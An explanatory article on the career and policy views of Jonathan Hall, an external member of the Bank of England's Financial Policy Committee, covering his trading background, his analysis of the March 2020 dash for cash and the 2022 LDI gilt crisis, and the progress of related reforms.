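# The career and policy views of Jonathan Hall, external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee

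## From trading to the Financial Policy Committee (1995 to 2020)

Jonathan Hall is a former interest-rate trader who sits on the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that identifies and acts on risks to the UK financial system as a whole. He is one of its external members, whom the Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints from outside the Bank to serve part-time for three years at a time. Hall joined on 1 September 2020 and leaves on 31 December 2026, according to Financial News' *Chancellor appoints former JPMorgan vice chairman Daniel Pinto* (2026). In office he has argued mostly about amplification, which is behaviour inside the financial system that makes an outside shock larger. His examples are the market turmoil of March 2020, the pension fund crisis of autumn 2022 and, as a future danger, trading by artificial intelligence (AI).

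### Physics, philosophy and interest rates

Hall read physics and philosophy at Exeter College, Oxford, from 1992 to 1995. He then spent eight years at Credit Suisse Financial Products, the derivatives arm of a Swiss bank, according to the CV he gave Parliament (Hall, 2020). A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a bond price or an interest rate. Hall traded interest rates for the firm, spending about two years each in London, Tokyo, Sydney and Hong Kong.

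Hall started in trading with no financial experience, and he thinks he probably owed the job to the success of another firm, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). LTCM was a hedge fund, a private investment fund that can bet on falling as well as rising prices, often with borrowed money. Its founders included Nobel prize winners. In *Monsters in the deep*, Hall (2024) recalled that LTCM was thriving in the mid-1990s and that rival funds and investment banks were hiring mathematicians to do the same kind of trading. He said people generally believed that the market offered free money to anyone clever enough to use the latest quantitative methods, and that a trader whose position lost money should double it. A senior colleague told him, only half joking, "The more you do, the more you make".

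The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the Russian one of 1998 ended that. LTCM almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to coordinate a rescue. Hall attributes this partly to LTCM's estimates of its possible losses, which left out data from earlier volatile markets, such as those of 1987. He also explains that when more and more money follows one strategy, each firm needs to borrow more to keep up its returns, so a change in conditions hurts everyone more. He said the episode taught him humility towards the market.

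Hall recalled this 26 years later, in a 2024 speech about AI for which he needed a precedent. But he had already likened some of the selling of March 2020 to 1998 in *Questions from Treasury Committee on the appointment of Jonathan Hall*, his written answers to MPs (Hall, 2020).

Goldman Sachs hired him in 2003 to run its UK interest-rate trading in London, and made him a managing director in 2006 and a partner in 2008. In 2010 he moved to New York to run all the bank's North American interest-rate trading. That covered US government bonds, the bonds and mortgage securities of federal agencies, interest-rate derivatives, and the pricing of the risk that the other party to a derivative defaults. He also worked on how the bank divided capital among its businesses.

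A clearing house, or central counterparty, stands between the buyer and seller of a derivative and honours the contract if either fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, the London clearing house LCH had to deal with the positions Lehman left behind. Hall told MPs that he personally took over the sterling portfolio. He later joined a working group that advised the Chicago exchange company CME on handling a default in its own clearing of interest-rate swaps.

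Hall left full-time work at Goldman in 2013 and stayed on as an advisory director in 2014 and 2015. The role was largely one of sitting on other bodies' boards and working groups:

- The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) is the trade body of the derivatives market. Hall sat on its board and its executive committee.
- Tradeweb runs electronic markets for bonds and derivatives. Hall sat on its board.
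- The Market Participants Group advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, on reforming the benchmark interest rates that financial contracts refer to.
- The Working Group on Sterling Risk-Free Reference Rates, convened by the Bank of England, worked on the sterling side of the same reform.

Libor, which banks produced by estimating their own borrowing costs, was the benchmark most in need of reform. In *Jon Hall reappointment questionnaire* (2023), Hall reported that contracts worth more than $300 trillion were moving to more robust rates and that 29 versions of Libor had ceased permanently. He gave much of the credit to Bank staff.

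Hall's last job in the markets was at Eisler Capital, a new "macro" hedge fund, meaning one that bets on broad movements in interest rates, currencies and economies. He helped its founder, Edward Eisler, another former Goldman partner, to set it up, and the two shared decisions on where to put its capital. Clarke (2016), in *The hot new hedge fund hiring Goldman Sachs and Credit Suisse traders*, reported that Hall joined in March 2016. His official Bank of England biography, *Jonathan Hall*, also dates the job from 2016, ending in 2018, but his CV gives 2015 as the start, perhaps because that includes time spent preparing the fund.

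After Eisler he went back to philosophy. He took a master's degree at the University of Edinburgh in 2018–2019, with a dissertation on conflicts between beliefs. He then began a doctorate in the philosophy of mind, studying how people form beliefs, respond to reasons and check their own thinking. He finished it in 2024, during his second term on the FPC, and Exeter College made him an honorary fellow the same year.

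### The committee

The British government had to bail out several banks during the 2008 crisis. Regulators had concentrated on supervising individual banks, and the crisis exposed a gap in the oversight of the financial system as a whole. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*, the FPC exists because of that gap. It began in interim form in 2011 and gained its legal powers in April 2013.

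The law gives the committee two objectives, which *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* (Bennett, Coppins and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The primary objective is to help the Bank protect and enhance the stability of the UK financial system, chiefly by finding, monitoring and reducing systemic risks, which threaten the whole system or a significant part of it. In doing so, the committee must not seriously damage the financial sector's capacity to contribute to growth over the medium or long term. The secondary objective, which gives way to the first, is to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Treasury sends the committee recommendations every year, and the committee must give reasons if it declines to follow them.

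The FPC has twelve voting members and one non-voting member, who represents the Treasury. Six of the voting members come from the Bank: the Governor, who chairs the committee, four Deputy Governors and the executive director for financial stability strategy and risk. The other six are the chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, and five external members.

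Its strongest power is the Direction, a binding instruction to the FCA or to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Parliament has allowed Directions in only three areas:

- the capital that banks must hold against lending to particular sectors;
- limits on how far banks, building societies and large investment firms can borrow;
- limits on mortgages relative to the value of the home or the income of the borrower.

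Capital here means money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The committee also sets the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up as risks grow and can draw on in bad times.

A Recommendation can cover a much wider range of subjects than a Direction but is less binding. The PRA and FCA must follow it or explain why they do not, and other bodies need not respond. In June 2014, the FPC recommended that lenders limit mortgages of 4.5 times income or more to 15% of their new residential loans. Bennett and colleagues counted 24 Recommendations between 2013 and September 2024. None of the three areas for Directions covers hedge funds or pension funds as investors, so the committee can only recommend, warn and persuade in the part of finance that Hall knows best.

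External members spend an average of 20 to 30 days a quarter on committee work and are paid £102,000 a year, according to HM Treasury's *External Member* (2026), an advertisement for one of the seats. Each quarterly round begins with about two weeks of briefings from Bank and FCA staff and ends with the meetings where the committee decides policy. External members challenge the Bank's own people in those meetings, and they speak in public and to Parliament. They may not represent any firm or industry. A unit of Bank officials supports them and helps with their speeches.

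The committee aims for consensus and votes only when it cannot reach one. Its published record reports disagreements, but often without names. In 2023 Hall quoted a typical example to MPs, in which "some members" saw merit in letting money market funds borrow to repay investors in a crisis and "others" saw dangers. He said he had pressed for more openness about such disagreements. Asked which consensus had made him most uncomfortable, he said none had. He said he had sometimes persuaded colleagues and sometimes given way to them, but did not say on which issues. Outsiders can therefore study his public arguments, but can seldom tell which decisions he changed.

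Hall draws on his philosophical reading to explain why the method works. He wrote that any group has blind spots and that its members want acceptance as well as truth, a weakness he calls "tribethink". He cited research by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who study human reasoning, as evidence that open argument among people who share an interest in the truth generally works better than averaging their separate opinions. He also thinks it helps that the FPC makes several unrelated decisions each quarter, because two members who clash on one may well agree on the next. He gave this account when he was up for a second term, and it is hard to check from outside.

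### Borrowing, selling and running out of cash

Hall's arguments use a few basic terms. A bank takes deposits and makes loans. A non-bank is any other financial firm, such as a pension fund, an insurer, a hedge fund or a money market fund (which holds very short-term debt and which many investors treat like cash). Market-based finance is lending and investment through markets and non-banks instead of bank loans.

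A gilt is a UK government bond. Its price falls when its yield, the return it offers a new buyer, rises. A firm that owns gilts can raise cash through a repo, which is short-term borrowing against securities. If the firm also holds derivatives, it must hand over cash or securities, called margin, to cover its losses or possible losses on those contracts.

Leverage is investing with borrowed money. The usual measure is total assets divided by total assets minus borrowing. Suppose a fund owns £100 million of gilts and borrowed £50 million to buy them. Its leverage is 100 ÷ (100 − 50), or 2. If gilt prices fall by 10%, the fund has £90 million of gilts and still owes £50 million, so its leverage rises to 90 ÷ 40, or 2.25, although it has borrowed nothing more. To get back to 2, it must sell £10 million of gilts just after the price has dropped and use the proceeds to repay debt. If many funds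 do this at once, their sales push the price down again.

A firm has a solvency problem when its debts exceed its assets. It has a liquidity problem when it has enough assets but cannot turn them into cash in time, for instance to meet a margin call. A liquidity problem can lead to a solvency problem if the firm has to sell at bad prices. In his 2020 answers, Hall borrowed a similar scheme from Jeremy Stein, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, who divided the dangers into insolvency, credit crunches and fire sales. A credit crunch can follow when lenders or depositors pull back together, and a fire sale gets worse when investors sell together.

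### The appointment of 2020

On 16 June 2020, Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, announced Hall's appointment to the seat that Martin Taylor had held until the end of March. According to *Jonathan Hall appointed to the Financial Policy Committee* (2020), 62 people applied and five made the shortlist. Two senior Treasury officials and Richard Sharp, an external member until 2019, held the interviews and advised the Chancellor.

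The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines such appointments, then sent Hall a questionnaire. He said he expected to contribute on reading signals from financial markets, Libor reform, margin and collateral, sources of cash in a crisis, clearing houses, and non-banks. He wanted to learn more about property, cyber security and newer banks. He wrote that the FPC should make risks less likely to build up, sudden shocks less likely to occur, and the system less likely to amplify them.

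Apart from the pandemic, he focused on the threat of a sudden change in correlation, the degree to which things move together. A portfolio is safe only as long as its parts do not all lose value at once. He wrote that US mortgage defaults in 2008 turned out to be far more closely linked than the models had assumed. He compared this to a health service that copes with 65 million people until many of them need the same treatment in the same month.

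The hearing, scheduled for forty minutes (UK Parliament, 2020), took place online on 20 July. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), the Conservative MP Steve Baker, who had noticed Hall's philosophy degrees, asked how the FPC could spot dangers that nobody was looking for. Hall wanted a "financial sentinel", which would use the Bank's regional agents and market contacts to pick up early warnings. He said that somebody in the market usually sees the problem months ahead, but that person may have been crying wolf for ten years. He would look for relationships that had suddenly flipped, cut perhaps a thousand oddities to 25 worth investigating, and expect five to be real. He admitted that building such a system would be tricky, but said, "I have at least three years to try." He added that the financial system also needed general resilience, because the FPC would probably miss the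 threat that eventually hit.

When Baker asked whether he approved of the Bank's recent monetary policy, including its bond purchases, Hall did not give a view. He replied that the Bank's committees needed clear mandates, independence and scrutiny, and that he would respond if monetary policy seemed to conflict with financial stability. He was firmer about Brexit, insisting that the UK must write the rules for its own financial sector. Asked about new powers for the FPC, he said he was open to them but was not asking for any: "I am not a power-grabber". He also defended the extra capital that banks had built up since 2008, saying there was little sign that it had held back lending.

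Hall had answered "No" to a question about conflicts of interest in the questionnaire, but that changed during his first term. By 2023 he had disclosed shares in Guardtime, which sells blockchain-based information security, and had agreed to stay out of FPC discussions of digital assets and central bank digital currency. He accepted the reasoning, but noted that the committee may have lost the benefit of his knowledge of the field.

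The Treasury Committee agreed its report on the day of the hearing and published it on 22 July. *Appointment of Jonathan Hall to the Financial Policy Committee* (2020) found that he had the "professional competence and personal independence" for the post. His long CV supported the finding of competence, but there was less support for the finding of independence, because no MP at the hearing asked about his investments or his ties to former employers. Hall began the first of two terms on 1 September.

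## Lessons from the market turmoil of March 2020 (2020 to 2021)

On 19 May 2021, eight months after joining the FPC, Hall gave the first of his four speeches, an online talk to Cardiff Business School. In *Building financial market resilience*, Hall (2021) explained why even the safest bond markets had stopped working properly at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and proposed six changes.

Hall began with a four-box table comparing banks and financial markets in good times and bad. It showed banks as resilient and markets as vulnerable in the 2020 shock. In the 2021 recovery, markets were supporting companies well, but he marked the banks "TBD" (to be determined). Businesses were telling the Bank's regional agents that lenders should be doing more. He noted that government support schemes had contributed considerably to the banks' resilience in 2020.

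The rest of the speech was about markets in bad times. Hall gave three reasons why households and businesses should care about these markets. First, non-banks held more than half of the financial sector's assets, and market debt supplied all of the net growth in debt finance to UK non-financial companies between 2008 and 2019. Second, households rely on pension funds and insurers for their savings. Third, central banks need markets to pass on their policy, but in March 2020 markets were making credit more expensive when the economy needed it to be cheaper.

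### The dash for cash

Frightened investors usually sell shares and buy government bonds, as they did until 9 March 2020. Over the next ten days, which the Bank calls the "dash for cash", they also sold government bonds to raise cash. Hall drew a map of the episode, from the first market moves to the damage.

Hall considered four of the moves in March 2020 predictable and rational. Share prices fell. International investors took money home, and sterling lost more than 12% against the dollar between 9 and 19 March. Volatility rose, and companies drew on their credit lines while they still could.

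Firms then faced two kinds of margin call on their derivatives. Variation margin covers losses to date, and the losing side pays it to the winning side. Initial margin covers possible future losses, so it rises with volatility, and both sides pay it to the clearing house. The fall in sterling led to variation margin calls on firms with currency derivatives, such as insurers and pension funds, while volatility raised initial margin for everyone. Each payment went to another firm, but Hall argued that the recipients, including clearing houses, invested the money more cautiously than the payers had, so the calls drained cash from the rest of the system.

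Firms without enough cash sold government bonds and took money out of money market funds. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, said in July 2025, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, that investors withdrew between 11% and 25% from the types of money market fund that do not invest only in government debt.

Overseas investors were also selling bonds, as were investment funds that held them to offset losses on shares. Hall put overseas investors' sales of US Treasuries at about $3.0 trillion, but the chart in the slides for his speech shows monthly sales without subtracting purchases, so the figure does not measure how far they cut their holdings. When bonds and shares began to fall together, the funds' supposedly safe portfolios became very risky. This was the sudden change in correlation that Hall had warned MPs about in 2020. He thought low yields might have helped cause it. Ten-year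 gilts yielded only 0.16% on 9 March, which gave investors little reason to hold them instead of cash.

Banks bought gilts and Treasuries as prices fell in March 2020, but not enough to match the selling. Hall accepted that the rules brought in after 2008 might have limited how much they could buy, but he did not want to loosen those rules at the expense of the banks' safety.

The trouble then spread to repo. Money market funds, which lend cash through repo, had less to lend once their investors withdrew money. Borrowing against government bonds became more expensive and harder to arrange, which hurt hedge funds that depended on it.

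Many of these funds were trading the "basis", the small gap between the price of a bond and the price of a future, a contract to buy or sell the bond at a set price on a later date. The fund buys the cheaper bond, sells the more expensive future and waits for the two prices to meet. Suppose it buys $100 million of bonds and expects to make $100,000 after costs. That is a return of 0.1%, so it borrows $98 million through repo and puts in $2 million of its own. Its leverage is 100 ÷ 2, or 50, and its return on its own money is 5%. But if the bonds fall by 1% against the futures before the prices meet, it loses $1 million, half of what it put in.

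In March 2020 the gap widened sharply. A fund with spare cash could have bought more bonds at a better price. Funds with too much leverage had to sell because they had hit their loss limits or their brokers demanded more margin, and these sales widened the gap further. Bailey estimated that hedge funds unwound $90 billion of positions.

The last part of the map covers principal trading firms, which trade electronically at high speed with their own money. They accounted for up to 60% of trading in the newest US Treasuries on the electronic platforms that dealers use. When volatility jumps, these firms withdraw their prices until it subsides. Hall called the result "jump-to-illiquidity", where a market that looks easy to trade in on most days suddenly becomes hard to trade in. In March 2020, the gap between buying and selling prices for Treasuries widened greatly, and traders still getting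 used to working from home made it worse.

Central banks ended the turmoil by buying government bonds on a huge scale. The purchases rescued hedge funds that had held on to their basis trades, and Hall told such funds not to count on another rescue, citing the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management.

The map shows well how sensible decisions by separate firms added up to a crisis, but not how much each one mattered. Hall presented it as his best understanding and drew on work that Bank staff had yet to publish. His evidence on hedge funds and fast traders was mostly American, although he argued that the weaknesses were global.

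### The six proposals

Hall traced the trouble to three weaknesses: leverage, promises to pay out cash faster than a firm can sell its assets, and "pro-cyclicality", the tendency of rules and behaviour to make a downturn worse. He made six proposals:

1. **Margin.** Clearing houses should make initial margin more predictable and less prone to leap in a crisis, and everyone who uses derivatives should plan for the calls. This addresses sudden demands for cash when cash is scarce.
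2. **Money market funds.** Regulators should make these funds able to pay out in a crisis, or investors should stop treating them as cash. The weakness is that the funds promise instant access to money they have invested in assets that can be hard to sell.
3. **Open-ended funds.** Funds that let investors leave on demand should hold assets they can sell in time, require longer notice, or use "swing pricing", which charges leavers for the cost of selling. Otherwise the first to leave do best, and everyone has a reason to run.
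4. **Market structure.** Authorities should judge any change in how markets work by its effect on liquidity in bad times as well as good. This addresses reliance on traders who disappear under stress.
5. **Jump-to-illiquidity and leverage.** Authorities should consider stronger duties for market makers, and higher minimum margins and "haircuts" for leveraged investors.
6. **Central bank tools.** Central banks should explore lending to a wide range of firms against government bonds, as a last resort when the first five measures are not enough.

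A haircut is the difference between the value of the securities a borrower hands over and the cash it receives. The hedge fund in the example above borrowed $98 million against $100 million of bonds, a haircut of 2%. The highest leverage a fund can reach this way is 1 divided by the haircut, so a 2% haircut allows leverage of 50, a 5% haircut allows 20, and a zero haircut sets no limit.

Much of this was already on the official agenda. The FSB had working groups on margin and money market funds, and Bailey had given a speech on the funds a week earlier. Hall credited the idea of wider central bank lending to several people, including his Bank colleague Hauser, for *From lender of last resort to market maker of last resort* (2021). Hall's speech was most useful for tying each reform to a particular failure in March 2020.

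### Should market makers have to quote?

The press focused on the idea of a duty on market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell at all times so that others can trade. *Bank of England policymaker questions market maker get-out clauses* (Jones, 2021), the Reuters report, led with it. Hall pointed out that the UK Debt Management Office requires its primary dealers, the banks that support the gilt market, to quote prices to customers in all conditions. Futures exchanges generally excuse market makers in "exceptional circumstances", and many bond trading platforms impose no duty unless local regulators require one.

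The market makers have a reasonable case. A firm that must keep buying while prices collapse takes on losses that others are trying to shed, and a trading firm with little capital could fail. It might protect itself by quoting prices too poor for anyone to use, leaving the market, or charging more in calm times. Hall agreed that withdrawing was "entirely rational" for each firm, but said regulators must weigh any protection for individual non-bank market makers against the harm it does to the whole system.

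That is a good reason to look again at the exemptions, but it does not show that a duty on market makers to keep quoting would work. The gilt market already had such a duty, and the gap between buying and selling prices still widened there in March 2020. Hall did not say how wide a quote could be and still meet the duty, or how a small firm would survive its losses. When Bailey listed the FSB's reforms in July 2025, he mentioned funds, margin and leverage, but no such duty.

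### What had become of the proposals by late 2026

International bodies have agreed standards on most of the other proposals, but countries have been slow to adopt national rules. Bailey warned in the same speech that the standards "mean little if jurisdictions do not implement them".

Global regulators published guidance on margin for clearing houses in 2022, and in 2024 the FSB told non-banks how to prepare for large margin calls. The Bank published near-final rules for UK clearing houses in November 2026. Wraight (2026) reported in *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* that the Bank had softened its earlier plans, that final rules would follow in 2027 and that clearing houses would have until 1 April 2028 to comply. Such rules can only do so much, because margin that rises less in a crisis usually has to be higher, and therefore more costly, the rest of the time.

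Money market funds have had a similar history. Sterling funds hold £300 billion, according to Reuters' *UK to tighten money market fund rules by end of year* (2026). In 2023 the FCA proposed that all money market funds hold 50% of their assets in a form they could turn into cash within a week. In June 2026 it reduced this to 40% for funds that let investors buy and sell at a constant price, and 20% for the others. It also planned to put the new levels in guidance instead of binding rules. The fund industry had questioned the 50% figure, and a Bank exercise suggested that withdrawals in a future crisis might be smaller. The FCA still intends to remove the link between a fund's liquid assets and the point at which its manager must consider charging or blocking investors who withdraw, which should make managers more willing to use their cash when they need it. The FCA planned to make its rules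 by the end of 2026, more than six years after the dash for cash.

The rules for open-ended funds are further along. The FCA's *PS26/17* (2026), published in August, sets final rules for funds sold to the public. These rules promote tools that make investors who leave pay the cost of selling assets. They take effect on 1 February 2027, with some provisions delayed until that August. The law firm CMS (2026) noted that the FCA would consult separately on funds that hold assets such as property but let investors leave daily, where the mismatch is greatest.

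The fourth proposal was a principle, so its progress is harder to measure. Its closest practical counterpart is the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, which examined how banks and non-banks would respond to the same severe shock. The results came out in November 2024. Robinson, in *Geopolitical Threats See Greater Risks To Outlook*, reported the Bank's warning that the sterling corporate bond market could suffer "a jump to illiquidity", the danger Hall had described in Cardiff.

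Hall's warning fits Britain better now than it did in 2021, because leverage in the gilt market has grown. In *Gilt edged resilience*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, reported that hedge funds now do as much as 60% of gilt trading and have gone from lending cash in gilt repo to borrowing a net £85 billion. She also wrote that half of the haircuts in trades outside a clearing house are zero.

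The Bank is considering two remedies: setting a minimum haircut on gilt repo that does not go through a clearing house, and sending more repo through one. If a dealer borrows £100 million from one fund and lends it to another, both trades take up room on its balance sheet. If both go through a clearing house, they can cancel out, which leaves the dealer room to do more business. Bank research that Breeden cited found that clearing all gilt repo would have cut UK dealers' repo exposures by 40% during the dash for cash.

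Most firms that replied to the Bank's consultation opposed making either remedy compulsory. According to the Bank of England's *Enhancing the resilience of the gilt repo market* (2026), they argued that:

- lenders already manage the risk across a client's whole portfolio, so a zero haircut on one trade can be safe;
- dealers borrow for short periods and lend for longer ones, so fewer trades would cancel out than in the US;
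- higher costs would push trading elsewhere and reduce demand for gilts;
- clearing houses would demand more margin in a crisis, when cash is short.

The last objection is the strongest, because margin calls were one of the main causes of trouble on Hall's own map. Breeden replied that clearing houses can moderate their calls and that lenders outside them also raise haircuts under stress. In the Bank's exercise, many banks said they would raise haircuts, often doubling them. She also doubted that careful management explained all the zero haircuts, since supervisors had found signs that dealers were competing for hedge funds' business. The firms gave the Bank few figures to support their claims about cost.

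The Bank has made some concessions. Pielichata (2026), in *We won't copy UST clearing mandate wholesale in UK*, reported that it would not simply adopt the American requirement to clear trades, and that any minimum haircut would take account of the whole portfolio. Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms* reported in November 2026 that both remedies were still under consideration. It also reported that hedge funds that lost money on French government bonds that autumn cut their positions elsewhere, including in gilt repo, which is the kind of behaviour the remedies are meant to contain. A Bank official nevertheless said, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market*, that gilt repo had held up during the tariff turmoil of April 2025 and the start of the Iran war in 2026. The Bank plans to publish its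 preferred package in the first half of 2027.

Hall's sixth proposal has progressed furthest. He wanted any lending to non-banks to carry very high haircuts and to be open only to firms that met proper standards, so that it would help well-run firms without encouraging others to borrow more. He expected practical difficulties in dealing with so many different firms. Butt (2024) set out the Bank's next steps towards such a tool in *Market Resilience, Non-Bank Financial Institutions And The Central Bank Toolkit*. The Bank now has one, the Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institutions Repo Facility, and by April 2026 firms were suggesting ways to make its settlement and handling of collateral more efficient.

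## Pension funds, leverage and public support for markets (2022 to 2025)

In autumn 2022 the gilt market came close to breaking down again, and the Bank of England bought gilts to steady it. This time the trouble came from liability-driven investment (LDI), a strategy in which a pension fund holds gilts, often with leverage, so that its assets move in line with the pensions it owes. Hall explained in a 2023 speech why LDI funds had to sell gilts into a falling market, and in a 2025 speech why the Bank should be ready to step in when something similar happens.

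### The gilt crisis of autumn 2022

A pension fund must make payments decades from now, and the cost of providing for them today depends on gilt yields. A payment of £100 due in 30 years costs about £55 to provide for today when gilts yield 2%, but only £31 when they yield 4%. A pension fund with enough long-dated gilts can ignore these swings, because the value of its gilts rises and falls with the cost of its future payments. Many British pension funds did not have enough money for that, and they also wanted shares and other investments that might earn enough to close the gap. So they put part of their money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to hold gilts worth more than the pension funds had paid in.

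About 85% of LDI, measured by the pension promises it covered, was in arrangements that each served a single pension fund. The other 15% was in pooled funds, in which smaller pension funds invested together. Bailey told the Treasury Committee in January 2023 that there were about 175 pooled funds, serving some 1,800 pension funds.

On 23 September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in its "mini-budget". The 30-year gilt yield rose by 1.3 percentage points within days. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds had buffers against a rise of about 1 percentage point. According to the Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) on LDI, the rise over four days was more than twice as large as any other since 2000.

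In *Risks from leverage*, a speech given that November, Breeden (2022) described the spiral that followed. Falling gilt prices raised the LDI funds' leverage and brought margin calls. Once a fund had used up its buffer, it had to get cash from its pension fund investors or sell gilts. Pooled funds typically gave investors a week or two to pay, which was far too slow. The funds' gilt sales threatened to push yields higher still and force more sales.

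On 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts every weekday until 14 October. The Treasury agreed to cover losses on up to £100 billion of purchases, but the Bank bought only £19.3 billion. It had sold all the gilts by mid-January 2023, at a gain of £3.8 billion for the Treasury. Breeden reported that LDI funds raised over £40 billion and sold over £30 billion of gilts during the operation.

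The FPC had recommended the action. In March 2020, buying bonds had served both monetary policy and financial stability. In 2022 the Bank was raising interest rates to fight inflation and about to start selling gilts, so it needed a separate reason to buy them. Hall later told MPs that the Bank had known it could not always rely on such a "divine coincidence", and that its staff had prepared the tools in advance.

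### A second term

Hall appeared with Bailey before the Treasury Committee on 16 January 2023. Asked whether trouble had been inevitable once interest rates left their very low levels, he said that the stress had come more from the speed of the rise than from the level of rates. He added that the post-2008 safeguards were good at dealing with large, concentrated firms. The LDI crisis came from many small firms, each unimportant alone, doing the same thing at the same time.

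Jeremy Hunt, then Chancellor, reappointed Hall for a second term on 1 March. *Jonathan Hall reappointed to the Financial Policy Committee* (2023) gave the term's end date as 31 August 2026, but the Bank now gives it as 31 December. The Treasury Committee endorsed the reappointment on 27 April and published his written answers to its questionnaire, according to Mondo Visione's *Jonathan Hall's CV And Questionnaire For The Treasury Select Committee* (2023).

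In those answers Hall described his work on the 2022 crisis as perhaps his most important contribution so far. He also discussed early warning, the subject of his "financial sentinel" idea in 2020. He said the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the mini-budget and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in the US had all hit markets exceptionally fast, and that any head start the Bank had was "measured in days rather than weeks". He did not think the Bank had missed specific market information that would have given more warning.

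In his evidence in January, Bailey said that the Bank's work on LDI with the Pensions Regulator in 2018 and 2019 had concentrated on single-investor arrangements because they were much bigger, but that the problem turned out to be in the pooled funds. That weakness built up slowly, and was the kind that a financial sentinel might have caught years earlier.

### Three responses to a fall in prices

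Hall gave his second speech, *With leverage comes responsibility*, at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London on 20 June 2023 (Hall, 2023). He asked his audience to imagine running a small pension fund. The value of its pension promises moves like that of £200 of long-dated gilts, but it has only £150 of assets. It puts £100 into an LDI fund, which borrows another £100 and buys £200 of gilts. It puts the remaining £50 into assets that should earn more. In the example, gilt prices then fall by 25%.

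| | Gilts | Borrowing | Fund's own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | £200 | £100 | £100 | 2 |
| After the fall | £150 | £100 | £50 | 3 |
| If it sells £50 of gilts | £100 | £50 | £50 | 2 |
| If it waits | £150 | £100 | £50 | 3 |
| If it raises £25 of capital | £150 | £75 | £75 | 2 |

The pension fund has a liquidity problem but no new solvency problem. Its promises have fallen from £200 to £150 and its assets from £150 to £100, so it is still £50 short.

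Selling brings leverage back to 2, but it leaves only £100 of gilts against £150 of promises. If yields then fall back, the promises will grow by more than the gilts. The sale also adds to the selling in the market. To restore its leverage, a fund must sell an amount equal to its loss multiplied by one less than its original leverage. In Hall's example that is £50 × 1, or £50. Pooled funds had leverage of 2 to 5, and sometimes more. At leverage of 5, a fund with £200 of gilts loses £20 if they fall by only 10%, and must then sell £80.

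Hall contrasted this with how a market normally steadies itself, with more people wanting to buy as a price falls below what an asset is worth. Funds with a leverage target sell instead, and their selling grows faster the further the price falls. In his charts, buyers cope with small falls, but sellers overwhelm them once the price has dropped by about 20%. Hall linked this to the jump-to-illiquidity he had described in 2021. He then added a shock like that of 2022, which lowered the fair price and made buyers less confident. The selling pushed the price well below its new fair level.

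The charts show how the mechanism works but do not measure it, because Hall picked the size of the flows at random. The 20% figure is therefore not an estimate for the gilt market. The idea was not new, and Hall credited similar work by the economist Hyun Shin on banks' risk limits.

Waiting avoids a sale for now and seems reasonable, since £150 of gilts easily covers a £100 loan. But if the gilts fall towards £100, the manager or the lender will sell the whole position at once to protect itself. Hall called this "cliff-edge" risk. The pension fund would lose both its investment and its protection, and the sudden sale could trigger the same kind of sale at other funds. In autumn 2022, long-dated gilts traded at less than half their value in January that year, a fall that would have wiped out the fund in the example.

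Only the third response, adding capital, avoids a sale. The £25 is half of what the pension fund put into other assets, so the fund must own assets it can sell quickly and have people ready to approve and send the money. Hall told the trustees who run pension funds to plan which assets they would sell and in what order.

Hall considered it "understandable" that some pension funds could not raise money before the Bank stepped in, given the speed of the fall. He was much more critical of those that still had not raised it after 13 days of stable markets. Gilt sales were heavy on the last day of the Bank's programme, and Hall said these sellers still needed their gilts but lacked the cash or the organisation to keep them. He said being small was "not an excuse", and argued that a pension fund that needs more than 13 days to raise capital should hold a buffer large enough to last that long. If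 it cannot hold such a buffer, he argued, it should not use leverage.

### How much of the fall the funds caused

Later research estimated how much damage the selling did, which Hall's charts could not show. In *Fire sales of safe assets*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) used records of almost every gilt, repo and derivative trade. They compared gilts of similar maturity, traded in the same hour, that differed mainly in how much of them LDI funds had held at the start of September. The mini-budget should have affected these gilts equally, so any extra fall in the price of those that LDI funds held heavily points to the funds' selling.

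The gap peaked at 6.9% and disappeared by the end of October. From this they calculated that LDI selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices after the mini-budget. The funds in their data sold £25.3 billion of gilts in five weeks. This figure excludes sales from arrangements that pension funds hold in their own names. Hedge funds had profited from the fall and could have bought gilts, but they seem to have waited for the lowest price.

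The estimate of one half is rough and could be too low, because LDI selling may also have pulled down the gilts used for comparison. One of the three researchers worked at the Bank, which has an interest in how people judge the episode. Still, the study supports Hall's main point with evidence he did not have in 2023.

*What caused the LDI crisis?*, a summary for the Bank's staff blog by Pinter and colleagues (2024), supports Hall's diagnosis less fully. They argued that too much leverage was probably not the core problem, since LDI debt came to at most 20% of the combined balance sheet of the LDI and pension funds. In their view, the problem was that only the LDI fund's own assets backed its debt.

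They gave the example of a pension fund with £100 that wants £150 of gilts. If it borrows £50 itself and gilts fall by 20%, it has £120 of gilts against £50 of debt and does not default. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall leaves the LDI fund with £120 of gilts and £120 of debt. The LDI fund is then in default, although the pension fund has £70 elsewhere. A reader of the blog doubted whether British pension funds are allowed to borrow directly, except for short-term cash needs. But life insurers, which held similar assets and kept the debt on their own books, had much less trouble. Dutch pension funds, which rely less on pooled funds, raised cash quickly when interest rates jumped earlier in 2022, according to the Bank for International Settlements.

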